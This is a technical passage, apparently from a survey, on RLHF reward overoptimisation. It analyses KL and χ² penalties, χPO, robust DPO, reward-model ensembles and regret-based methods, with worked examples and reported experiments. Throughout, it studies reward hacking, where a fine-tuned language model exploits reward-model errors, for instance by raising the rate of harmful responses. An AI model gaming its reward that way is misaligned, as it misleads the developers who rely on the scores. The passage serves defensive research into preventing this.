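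They also prove that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's chosen reward. For a single response under a KL penalty, this result is weak because every policy satisfies it. At the RLHF optimum, r̂ − β·log(π/π_ref) equals β·log Z for every response, so the worst-case reward is constant and all policies are optimal for it. The RLHF policy differs from the others because it does well against all the rewards the adversary could choose, not only the worst-case one.

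Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe those options exactly. Adding a constant to Δ lowers E_π[r̂ − Δ] and raises the price by the same amount, so we can always shift Δ until the price is zero. The adversary can then choose any Δ that satisfies

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

(The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so its formula has β·Δ in the exponent.) For every Δ in this set, the policy's expected reward under r̂ − Δ is at least E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

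By Jensen's inequality, the condition implies E_ref[Δ] ≤ 0, so the adversary can't lower the reference model's average reward and must offset any reduction on some responses with increases on others. For a response with reference probability p, the adversary can lower the reward by at most β·log(1/p), and can reach that limit only by raising all other rewards without bound. At β = 0.463, the limit is 0.32 for a response the reference model gives half the time, 2.13 for one it gives 1% of the time, and 6.4 for one it gives once in a million times.

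A stronger penalty enlarges the set of reward perturbations the policy is robust to. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world where an agent gets 5 points for reaching a reward and loses 1 for stepping in water. With strong regularisation, the policy withstands larger cuts to the reward of its preferred moves, but its guaranteed value is lower. With weak regularisation, it hardly differs from an unregularised policy. They calculate the worst perturbations for each policy, which shows what the penalty protects against in theory, but they don't test whether errors in learned rewards resemble these perturbations.

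### Is KL regularisation a form of robustness?

KL-regularised optimisation is mathematically equivalent to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) over a set of rewards, since the two problems have the same value and the same best policy. But in DRO the ambiguity set is usually based on evidence about what is unknown. Here the set is centred on the proxy reward and shaped by π_ref and β, without any data about the reward model's accuracy, so it is not guaranteed to contain the true reward.

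With the reversed reward and β = 0.463, the true reward is not in the set. The reward model overrates the harmful response by 2 and is right about the harmless one, so E_ref[exp(e/β)] is about 1.74. Adding 0.257 to the true reward of both responses brings it into the set without changing which response is better. A large enough constant does the same for any reward with bounded error, so membership in the set means little unless we know how large a constant was needed. That constant is the last term of the lower bound.

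Similar redundancy affects reward sets in longer tasks. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sets defined by a divergence between rewards contain many rewards that rank all policies identically. An adversary that searches such a set with noisy estimates can waste steps moving between these equivalent rewards. Their method keeps one reward from each equivalent group, which leaves the worst-case value unchanged. They report that it gives higher returns and smaller losses under perturbed rewards than standard robust methods do. The distance between two reward functions can therefore be a poor guide to the difference in the behaviour they produce.

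Husain and colleagues prove the duality for any convex penalty, not just KL, so every such penalty is robust against some adversary. Brekelmans and colleagues work out the corresponding sets for a family of divergences. To prefer KL on these grounds, a developer would need reason to think that the actual errors have small exponential moments under the reference model.

Another objection is that the penalty doesn't correct the proxy's mistakes. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) call KL control a last-resort hedge because it still maximises a wrong reward, only within a smaller region. In the running example, the reversed reward raises harm above the reference model's 1% at every finite β.

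This doesn't contradict the duality. The penalty acts like a correction of β·log(π/π_ref) to the reward, but the correction depends on how far the policy has moved, not on the reward model's errors. Two responses with the same proxy score and the same reference probability are treated the same, even if one resembles thousands of labelled examples and the other none.

### Reward models that disagree

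A more direct method gives each response a distribution of possible rewards, p(r|x,y), for instance from several reward models trained separately. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, let an adversary reweight this distribution and charge it β times the KL divergence from p. The same duality gives the worst case in closed form, as an effective reward:

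r_eff = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The average here is over possible rewards for one response, whereas the average in the KL penalty is over the reference model's responses. If p puts all its probability on a single value, the effective reward r_eff equals that value, with no correction. Training uses r_eff as the reward in the ordinary RLHF objective, which still includes its own KL penalty.

Hahami and colleagues show that this formula connects the three usual ways of combining an ensemble of reward models. As β goes to infinity, the adversary can no longer change p, and r_eff becomes the average score. As β goes to zero, r_eff becomes the lowest score. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², r_eff is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the reward models.

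Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1 the variance rule gives a reward far below the lowest score any model assigned. Hahami and colleagues note this failure but still recommend the rule for small ensembles. With five models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%, and the exact formula depends on even finer details of the distribution. The exact formula is also too optimistic on average when it is computed from only a few sampled models.

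The paper's proposed default sets the variance coefficient to 1/(2β), using the β of the policy's KL penalty. This saves a hyperparameter, but the paper acknowledges that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be tied together. A developer may trust the reward model and still want to preserve the reference model's style, or distrust the reward model and want large changes elsewhere. The sign of the correction also depends on the derivation. The robust derivation lowers the reward of uncertain responses, while a Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives an effective reward of β·log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises it. Pessimism is therefore a choice about how to act under uncertainty and needs a separate justification.

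The method also detects errors only when the reward models disagree. If they all make the same mistake, the variance is zero and the mistake goes uncorrected. In the running example, an ensemble of ten reversed reward models would favour the harmful response as strongly as one would. The paper is purely theoretical, so it has no evidence on how often this happens.

### Uncertainty estimated from comparisons

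*Robust DPO* takes its ambiguity set from the preference data. For each response, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, allow the true reward to lie anywhere within κ of the estimate r̂. The worst case is always r̂ − κ, so the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((r̂(x,y) − κ(x,y))/β).

This is the usual optimum with each probability multiplied by exp(−κ/β) and then normalised, so in principle developers can adjust a finished DPO model without retraining it.

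They calculate κ from a graph whose nodes are the responses and whose edges are weighted by the number of comparisons between each pair. Responses with few comparisons, or connected to the rest only through long chains, get a large κ. With only two responses, κ is proportional to 1/√N after N comparisons, but it is the same for both, so it cancels in the normalisation. The method therefore changes the policy only if κ differs between responses.

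Unlike the duality for the KL penalty, this construction comes with a theorem that the set contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, rewards are bounded and the comparison graph is connected. The last condition is a problem for language models, because most possible responses never appear in any comparison.

In a grid world with unevenly distributed comparisons, robust DPO earned about 7% more reward than DPO and violated constraints 73% less often. For a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, Ahmed and colleagues replaced κ with a score based on how ambiguous a preference was according to the model. Accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed at 58%, and the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses grew slightly, from 21.97 to 23.05. The method had shrunk this gap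 in the grid world, so the language model result is weak evidence that the same mechanism applied in both cases.

### Regret instead of reward

Maximising worst-case reward can be too cautious. Wang and colleagues propose minimising worst-case regret instead, where regret is the difference in expected reward between the best policy for a possible reward and the chosen policy. Their ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of reward distributions around the proxy. Because only average rewards affect the expected score, this set reduces to the reward vectors whose absolute differences from the proxy sum to at most δ over all responses.

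Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ = 0.5. Against the worst reward in the set, the best policy splits its probability evenly between the top two. A policy's worst-case score is E_π[r̂] minus δ times its largest probability, so splitting the probability raises the score even though the first response has the highest proxy reward. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret gives the first response 70% and the second 30%.

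| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Wang and colleagues prove that, if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, their robust regret method earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case method. But under that assumption, always choosing the response with the highest proxy reward would earn the most, so robust regret does at least as well only because it is less cautious than the worst-case method.

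The policy a method falls back on matters when the reward ranks responses wrongly. As δ grows, the regret-minimising policy approaches a uniform distribution over responses. In the running example with the reversed reward, a set just large enough to contain the true reward has δ = 2, and the regret-minimising policy then gives the harmful response 75% of the time. Even with unlimited δ, this rate falls only to 50%. A strong KL penalty brings it back towards 1%, because harmful responses are already rare under the reference model. The practical algorithm starts from the reference model and takes a limited number of steps, so it wouldn't move straight to these extreme policies, but its theory doesn't account for the benefit of a safe starting point.

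Wang and colleagues use the Donsker-Varadhan formula to bound the average absolute reward error under the new policy by the policy's KL divergence from the reference model plus a term for errors under that model. Their algorithm therefore lets the ambiguity budget grow with measured KL, without adding a KL penalty. It gives extra reward to high-scoring sampled responses that the policy rarely produces.

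They tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. A small reward model served as the proxy, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The two agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives the average over five runs at the point where each method scored highest on the larger reward model.

| Method | Gain on the larger model | Proxy gain | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
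| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble, mean minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Robust regret did best. Worst-case reward and both ensemble methods did worse than ordinary training with no correction, and penalising disagreement improved the ensemble only slightly. This is evidence against assuming that more pessimism yields more true reward. However, the experiment tested only one small policy. It also used the larger reward model to help set the ambiguity budget and tune the method, so robust regret's advantage might shrink where no better reward model is available.

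The experiment doesn't show that robust regret beats KL regularisation, because the training loss contained no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues measured KL only to plot the results and adjust the budget. The distances are also far larger than those at which the lower bound on true gain leaves a comfortable margin. At 32.5 nats, a Gaussian error with standard deviation s could make the true gain about 8s smaller than the proxy gain, so a proxy gain of 2.53 guarantees an improvement only if s is below about 0.31.

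## Learned reward models and the responses their data cover

A reward model learns from a finite set of labelled responses, and most of those usually come from the reference model. It can score the reference model's responses accurately and still be badly wrong about what a fine-tuned policy writes. With e = r̂ − r as the reward model's error, as before,

true gain = proxy gain − (E_π[e] − E_ref[e]).

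The bracket is the change in average error, and its size depends on how well the labelled data cover the responses the new policy favours.

### How reward error grows with distance

Suppose we know the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's own responses. With w for the density ratio, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[w·|e|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²])·√(E_ref[e²]) = √(1 + χ²)·√(E_ref[e²]).

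The last step holds because w has mean 1 and variance χ² under the reference model. The average error under π is therefore at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under π_ref.

If the reward model's mean squared error is 0.01, its root-mean-square error is 0.1. Best-of-100 sampling has a χ² of up to 49.3, and √50.3 is about 7.1, so the average error can grow from 0.1 to 0.71. It grows this much when the error is proportional to the density ratio. The reward model would then be off by less than 0.01 on all but its highest-scoring 5% of responses, and by 1.4 at the very top. This pattern is plausible because overrated responses tend to rank near the top.

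No comparable lemma holds for KL. A reward model can have a mean squared error of 0.01 and still be off by 100 on a response with probability one in a million. Raising that response's probability to 1% takes a KL of only 0.08 nats and increases the average error by 1. The same policy has a χ² of about 100, so the χ² bound correctly gives a possible error of about 1.

Preference data identify only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so Huang and colleagues state the lemma for differences. Let ε² be the mean squared error in r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y′) when both responses come from the reference model. If y comes from π instead, the same proof shows that the average absolute error in the difference is at most √((1 + χ²)·ε²). The difference between two independent responses' errors has twice the variance of one response's error, so the variance of one response's error within a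 prompt is ε²/2. By the general χ² bound, the average error then changes by at most √(χ²·ε²/2) when responses come from π instead of the reference model.

Comparisons also measure large differences in reward poorly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose the better of two responses 99.3% of the time if their rewards differ by 5, and 99.8% of the time if they differ by 6. Telling these two cases apart takes roughly fifty times as many comparisons as telling a difference of 0 from a difference of 1, where the rates are 50% and 73%.

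### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

The quantity under the square root has its own name in reinforcement learning theory. The coverage coefficient of a policy is the average density ratio over its own responses,

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = 1 + χ².

The coefficient equals 1 for the reference model and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare in the data. In the running example, it is 1.01 for a policy that never gives the harmful response and 100 for one that always does.

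A training method has a single-policy guarantee if, for any comparator π*, the number of labels it needs to do about as well as π* depends only on C(π*). An all-policy guarantee is weaker because the number of labels depends on the largest coefficient among all the policies that training might return. If the required number of labels is proportional to the coefficient, matching the harmless policy takes about a hundred times as many labels under an all-policy guarantee as under a single-policy one.

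We can see where the difference comes from by looking at a method that simply maximises the proxy. Its policy π̂ has at least as high a proxy reward as π*, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e],

where J is the expected true reward. The error under π* depends on the coverage of π*, which may be good. But the error under π̂ depends on the coverage of whatever policy the method picked, and a method that chases high scores tends to pick one the data cover badly.

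A single-policy guarantee holds for every comparator, including the reference model, whose coefficient is 1. The trained policy can therefore do worse than the reference model by at most the statistical error on well-covered responses, and this bound on the risk gap shrinks as the number of labels grows.

A χ² penalty provides this protection. Let s be the standard deviation of the error under the reference model. The general χ² bound, followed by the fact that a square is never negative, gives

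true gain ≥ proxy gain − s·√χ² ≥ proxy gain − β·χ² − s²/(4β).

The reference model has a proxy gain of 0 and a χ² of 0, so the policy that maximises proxy gain minus β·χ² scores at least 0 on that objective. Its true gain is therefore at least −s²/(4β). With s = 0.1 and β = 0.05, fine-tuning can lower true reward by at most 0.05, wherever the errors lie. With a KL penalty, the corresponding term in the lower bound on true reward involves an average of exp(e/β). However small the mean squared error is, it does not limit that average.

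This approach, which researchers call pessimism, evaluates each policy by a low estimate of its value, and the estimate is lower where there is less data.

### A rare response that nobody labelled

Consider a response to which the reference model gives probability 1/n. A sample of n labelled responses misses it about 37% of the time. Suppose the reward model then gives it a score of 1, although its true reward is 0, and correctly gives everything else 0. The KL optimum multiplies reference probabilities by exp(r̂/β), so the odds of the rare response become about

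exp(1/β)/n.

These odds stay below even only if the penalty β exceeds 1/ln n. Increasing the data a thousandfold, from n = 1,000 to n = 1,000,000, only halves this threshold, from 0.145 to 0.072.

Under a χ² penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives a density ratio that is linear in the score, with slope 1/(2β), wherever the ratio is positive. The ratio on the rare response is then about 1 + 1/(2β), so β only needs to exceed roughly 1/n to keep that response's probability below one half. The table gives the rare response's probability for n = 1,000.

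| β | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.35% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 5.1% |

Equal values of β don't make penalties equally strong, so the table alone isn't a fair comparison. A developer worried about the rare response could raise β under KL, but a strong penalty also suppresses small, genuine improvements. Suppose the reference model splits almost evenly between two ordinary answers with true rewards 0.1 and 0, giving the better one 50% of the time. The reward model scores both correctly but still gives the rare response a false score of 1. Under KL, the policy gives the better answer at most 57% of the time, at β ≈ 0.25. With a χ² penalty and β = 0.025, it gives the better answer 98% of the time and the rare response 2%.

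Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound with a similar construction. It has two equally common prompts, and the reference model gives a safe answer to each half the time. On the first prompt, the safe answer is slightly better than the rest. On the second, the safe answer has reward ½, and one of two rare responses has reward 1 while the other has reward 0. Each rare response has probability 1/(2n) under the reference model, where n is the number of comparisons in the data. With probability at least 6%, neither rare response appears in those comparisons. The learner then can't tell from the data which one has reward 1, and may guess wrong.

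The comparator always gives the safe answer, so its density ratio is only 2. If β is at most 1/(2·ln n), a KL-regularised policy that has guessed wrong scores at least 1/16 less than this comparator. (The threshold is half the earlier one because the safe answer scores ½.) If β is larger, the gap is at least ln 2/(16·ln n). This bound is about 0.006 for n = 1,000, but multiplying the data by 1,000 only halves it, whereas an error proportional to 1/√n would shrink about 32-fold.

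The bound covers DPO with or without an added supervised loss. Its worst-case construction uses two candidate reward functions and breaks ties against the learner. A real reward model might score an unlabelled response correctly because it resembles labelled ones. But the construction shows that no choice of β gives KL regularisation a general single-policy guarantee with errors of order 1/√n.

### χPO

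To get such a guarantee in practice, Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the density ratio with

φ(z) = z + log z,

and minimises

−E[ log σ( β·φ(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·φ(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ],

after clipping the difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R, where true rewards lie between 0 and R.

The function φ comes from a penalty that adds KL to half of χ². For a penalty of the form E_ref[f(w)], the best policy satisfies r = β·f′(w) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here f(w) = (w − 1)²/2 + w·log w, so f′(w) = w + log w. The χ² part provides the pessimism. The KL part is included because the optimum under χ² alone can give some responses zero probability, and the reward for those responses can't be recovered from the policy. Any weight on the logarithm greater than 0 and at most 1 gives the same guarantee.

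With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 requires φ to differ by 10 between two responses. If the density ratio on the worse response is about 1, DPO needs a ratio of about 22,000 on the better one, while χPO needs only about 8.8.

The theorem assumes that the comparisons use responses from the reference model, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the policy class Π contains the optimum of the penalised objective. It also assumes that the clipped differences, before clipping, never exceed some bound V. With probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's policy π̂ then satisfies, for all comparators at once,

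J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V·e^(2R)·√(C(π*)·L/n) + β·C(π*) + V²·e^(4R)·L/(β·n),

where n is the number of comparisons, L = log(|Π|/δ) measures the size of the policy class, and ≲ leaves out a universal constant. The β·C(π*) term is the cost of being too cautious, and the last term is the cost of overoptimisation, which grows as β shrinks. With the best β for a given comparator, the whole error is of the same order as the first term.

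The theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee. With R = 1, V = 2, L = 100 and a million comparisons, the first term is about 0.15 even for the reference model, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. If R = 5 and V = 10, the same accuracy takes about 200 million times as many comparisons. The exponential factor arises because a comparison provides little information when raters almost all agree, and Huang and colleagues regard it as inherent to the Bradley-Terry model. They suggest fitting an explicit reward model and using a smoothed χ² penalty to avoid the dependence on V.

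Choosing β is also difficult because the best value depends on the coverage of a comparator the developer doesn't know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for every comparator, but the error then grows with C(π*) instead of its square root. Some β achieves the better rate for all comparators at once, but Huang and colleagues know of no way to find it from data.

Single-policy coverage is also not enough if preferences are inconsistent, as when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function fits such preferences, so the usual goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. To identify one, we need to know how it fares against other policies, which the data may not cover. Huang and colleagues construct two cases in which the data cover the unbeaten policy well, yet every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 in one of them, however many comparisons it gets.

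They tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with about one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the trained model's summaries against baseline ones. The table gives average win rates over three runs, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
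| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

In the usual setting for DPO, one pass with β = 0.05, χPO and DPO perform about equally. χPO is far better when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. Part of this advantage comes from χPO's stronger penalty. Near the reference model, half of χ² is about equal to KL, so χPO's combined penalty is about twice as strong as DPO's at the same β. The experiment is therefore good evidence that χPO is less sensitive to its settings, but much weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

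### Can a supervised loss supply the pessimism?

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, propose a different change to DPO: adding an ordinary supervised loss that rewards the model for imitating trusted responses. Their argument starts from a game between the policy and an adversary who picks the reward function. The policy maximises, and the adversary minimises,

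ℓ(r) + α·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)).

Here ℓ(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons, α > 0 is a weight, and "base" is a distribution of responses that the data cover well, such as the preferred responses. The adversary chooses a reward function that fits the labels but gives the policy a low reward. Lowering the reward of well-labelled responses worsens the fit, but the adversary can lower the reward of unlabelled responses without worsening it, so the policy gains little by moving towards unlabelled responses.

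This game is hard to solve for a language model, so Liu and colleagues reverse the order of play and let the adversary commit to a reward first. The best reply is then the usual RLHF optimum, which brings the bracket to β·log Z − E_base[r]. Writing the reward as β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log Z, as DPO does, cancels the normalising term. Apart from a constant, what remains is

DPO loss − αβ·E_base[log π(y|x)],

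which is DPO plus a supervised loss on the base responses.

A small example from the paper shows the benefit of the supervised loss. Three responses a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and reference probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The only comparison in the data labels a as better than b. The DPO loss is smallest when b has probability zero, however the rest is divided between a and c, so a policy that gives c half the time minimises it. With the supervised loss on a added, the only solution is to give a every time. According to Liu and colleagues, changing β in DPO only rescales the gradient from each comparison, while the supervised term changes its direction.

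For the original game, they prove an error bound of order C²·√(N/n), where C is their own measure of how well the data cover the comparator and N measures the complexity of the reward class. In experiments with two series of 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models, the combined loss did better than DPO on standard chat benchmarks, and the probability of the preferred responses fell much less during training.

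Huang and colleagues object to the reversal. Letting the adversary move first gives the same result only if the reward class is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. Classes of neural networks generally aren't convex. In the lower-bound construction, the class contains only two reward functions, which disagree about which rare response is good. The supervised loss is the same for both, so the learner can't use it to choose between them. The original game would still work there, because if a policy favours one rare response, the adversary picks the reward function that favours the other.

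If the class in the same example also contained the average of the two functions, as a convex class would, that average would score both rare responses ½, the same as the safe answer. Minimising the combined loss would select that average, and the resulting policy would give the two rare responses a total probability of at most about 2/n.

Huang and colleagues are right that the proof for the practical method needs an assumption that language models don't satisfy exactly. It is less clear how much this matters, because a large network may be able to represent something close to the average of any two reward functions it can learn. Given their objection, the general guarantee no longer holds, but the Zephyr results suggest that the supervised loss is still useful.

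### Faster learning when the KL objective is the goal

The lower bound against KL measures success by true reward alone. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, instead measure it by the penalised objective,

Q(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

with the true reward r. On this measure, KL regularisation makes learning faster.

The reason is that Q is curved around its maximum. Let π* be the RLHF optimum for the true reward. The identity behind the Donsker-Varadhan formula gives Q(π*) − Q(π) = β·KL(π‖π*). If π̂ is the optimum for a reward model whose errors are small compared with β, this KL divergence is about Var(e)/(2β²), so

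Q(π*) − Q(π̂) ≈ Var(e)/(2β),

where the variance is taken over responses from π*. With β = 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 costs 0.01 and one of 0.05 costs 0.0025. Halving the error thus cuts the shortfall to a quarter. The squared error of a fitted reward model shrinks like 1/n, so the labels needed for an accuracy of ε grow like 1/(βε), and not like 1/ε² as in earlier analyses. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that is 10,000 against a million, before constant factors. (The paper writes η for 1/β.) Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in general than the smaller of these two rates, so the advantage disappears once ε is as large as β.

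A good score on Q also protects against a positive risk gap. The reference model's own KL is zero, so Q(π_ref) is simply its true reward. Any policy within ε of the best Q therefore satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref) + β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) − ε.

The faster rate does not carry over to maximising true reward, because the RLHF optimum can fall short of a comparator by up to β times the comparator's KL from the reference model. For a comparator 4.6 nats away, such as one that always finds a proof the reference model finds 1% of the time, a shortfall of at most ε is guaranteed only if β ≤ ε/4.6. Substituting the largest such β into 1/(βε) gives 4.6/ε², which is the slow rate.

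The result also requires coverage, but Zhao and colleagues define it through reward functions. D² is the largest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of their squared difference on one response to their mean squared difference under the reference model. It is small if candidates that agree on typical responses must agree on all responses. For rewards that are linear in d features, D² is of order d with a suitable reference model. But if two candidates differ only on a response with probability 1/n, D² is at least n.

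Their algorithm collects labels in two rounds. It first labels responses from the reference model, fits a reward model to them, and computes the corresponding RLHF optimum. It then labels responses from that intermediate policy and fits the final reward model to both sets. Ignoring factors for the reward range and the size of the reward class, the first round needs D²/β² labels and the second needs 1/(βε). With β = 0.1, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001, each round needs about 10,000 labels. If the second round's count were also multiplied by the coverage term D², the total would be about a million. For preference labels, both counts again include a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range.

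This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' lower bound, which concerns datasets too small to include the rare response at all. In the rare-response example, the first round would need n/β² labels, enough for the response to appear about 1/β² times.

Online labels also correct the errors that the policy exploits, but only if raters recognise them. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.1, the intermediate policy gives the overrated response 95.7% of the time, so almost all the second-round labels would be for that response, and the error would quickly disappear. If raters also overrate the response, however, more labels will reinforce the error. An offline method collects no new labels, so it cannot correct errors this way.

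Zhao and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to the class they fit. The 2026 paper on misspecification, mentioned in connection with heavy tails, relaxes this assumption.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Mean squared error makes sense if the proxy is meant to predict the true reward on the same scale. Many proxies aren't, such as average vehicle speed used as a stand-in for short commutes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, γ, on the reference policy's behaviour. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward below the reference policy's, which is the same as a positive risk gap.

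To derive their bound, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model, and call them z (true) and z̃ (proxy). The difference z̃ − γz has mean 0 and variance

1 + γ² − 2γ·γ = 1 − γ².

By the general χ² bound, its average under π is at most √((1 − γ²)·χ²). Rearranging gives

E_π[z] ≥ (1/γ)·( E_π[z̃] − √((1 − γ²)·χ²) ).

With a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. This bound is valid but loose, because the true gain here is 0.8 standard deviations. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², which is 1, and it reaches that limit only if w − 1 equals z̃ on every response. The true gain is then the average of z·z̃ under the reference model, which is the correlation of 0.8.

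The bound is in fact exact only when the true gain is zero, because equality requires w − 1 to be proportional to z̃ − γz, which is uncorrelated with z. It is therefore better as a test of whether the true reward has improved than as an estimate of how much. A policy passes the test if

proxy gain/√χ² > √(1 − γ²).

The left side is the correlation between the density ratio and the proxy.

For a Gaussian proxy, an RLHF optimum that gains one standard deviation passes if γ is above 0.65. The threshold is much higher under stronger optimisation. Among the three policies compared earlier, each with a proxy gain of 2.51 standard deviations, best-of-100 needs a correlation above 0.934, the quantilizer above 0.948, and the RLHF optimum above 0.994. The RLHF optimum has the highest threshold because its χ² is so large.

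The test has limits even when χ² is known. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves both rewards, but the bound is at most zero for every policy. Developers also need to know γ, which they can estimate only by judging the true reward on a sample of the reference model's behaviour.

Maximising the bound means maximising the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², and the multiple is smaller when the correlation is higher. In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters over time. Slight changes in actions can lead to very different situations. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove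 that almost none of the penalties based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in such tasks. For a single response to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

They tested both kinds in four simulated tasks and in language model fine-tuning, where a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

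| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

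Optimising the proxy without a penalty was harmful in every task, although the proxy correlated with the true reward under each reference policy. In pandemic policy and glucose control, a penalty on actions did not clearly improve on the reference policy, and moving the penalty to the occupancy measure mattered more than replacing KL with χ². χ² had a large advantage over KL only in the gridworld.

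For the language model, χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to pick the best penalty strengths, which a developer usually can't do. χ² has a practical advantage here because it performed well over a wider range of strengths.

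## Estimating the risk gap from samples

Most of the bounds so far use averages over all prompts and all possible responses, such as the reference model's risk or the exact KL divergence, but a developer has only finite samples. Suppose 10,000 responses from the reference model include no harmful ones. Its harm rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the sample would contain a harmful response more than 95% of the time. A fine-tuned model within a KL budget of 0.1 nats could raise a rate of 0.03% to 2.8%. If the developer also tests 10,000 responses from the fine-tuned model and finds none harmful, the upper limit on that model's harm rate falls from 2.8% to 0.03%.

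Generalisation theory describes how far a sample average can lie from the true average, including in the harder case where developers use the same sample to choose the model.

### Testing both models directly

The simplest method is to draw n prompts, sample one response to each from both models, and label the cost of every response. For each prompt, subtract the reference model's cost from the fine-tuned model's. The average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the risk gap. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

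|average difference − risk gap| ≤ √(2·log(2/δ)/n).

For 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.086. An interval of ±0.086 is too wide to detect a rise in harm from 1% to 3%, and narrowing it to ±0.01 takes about 74,000 prompts. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it allows for the largest possible variance. In this example the variance of the difference is only 0.039. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance and gives about ±0.020 for the same 1,000 prompts.

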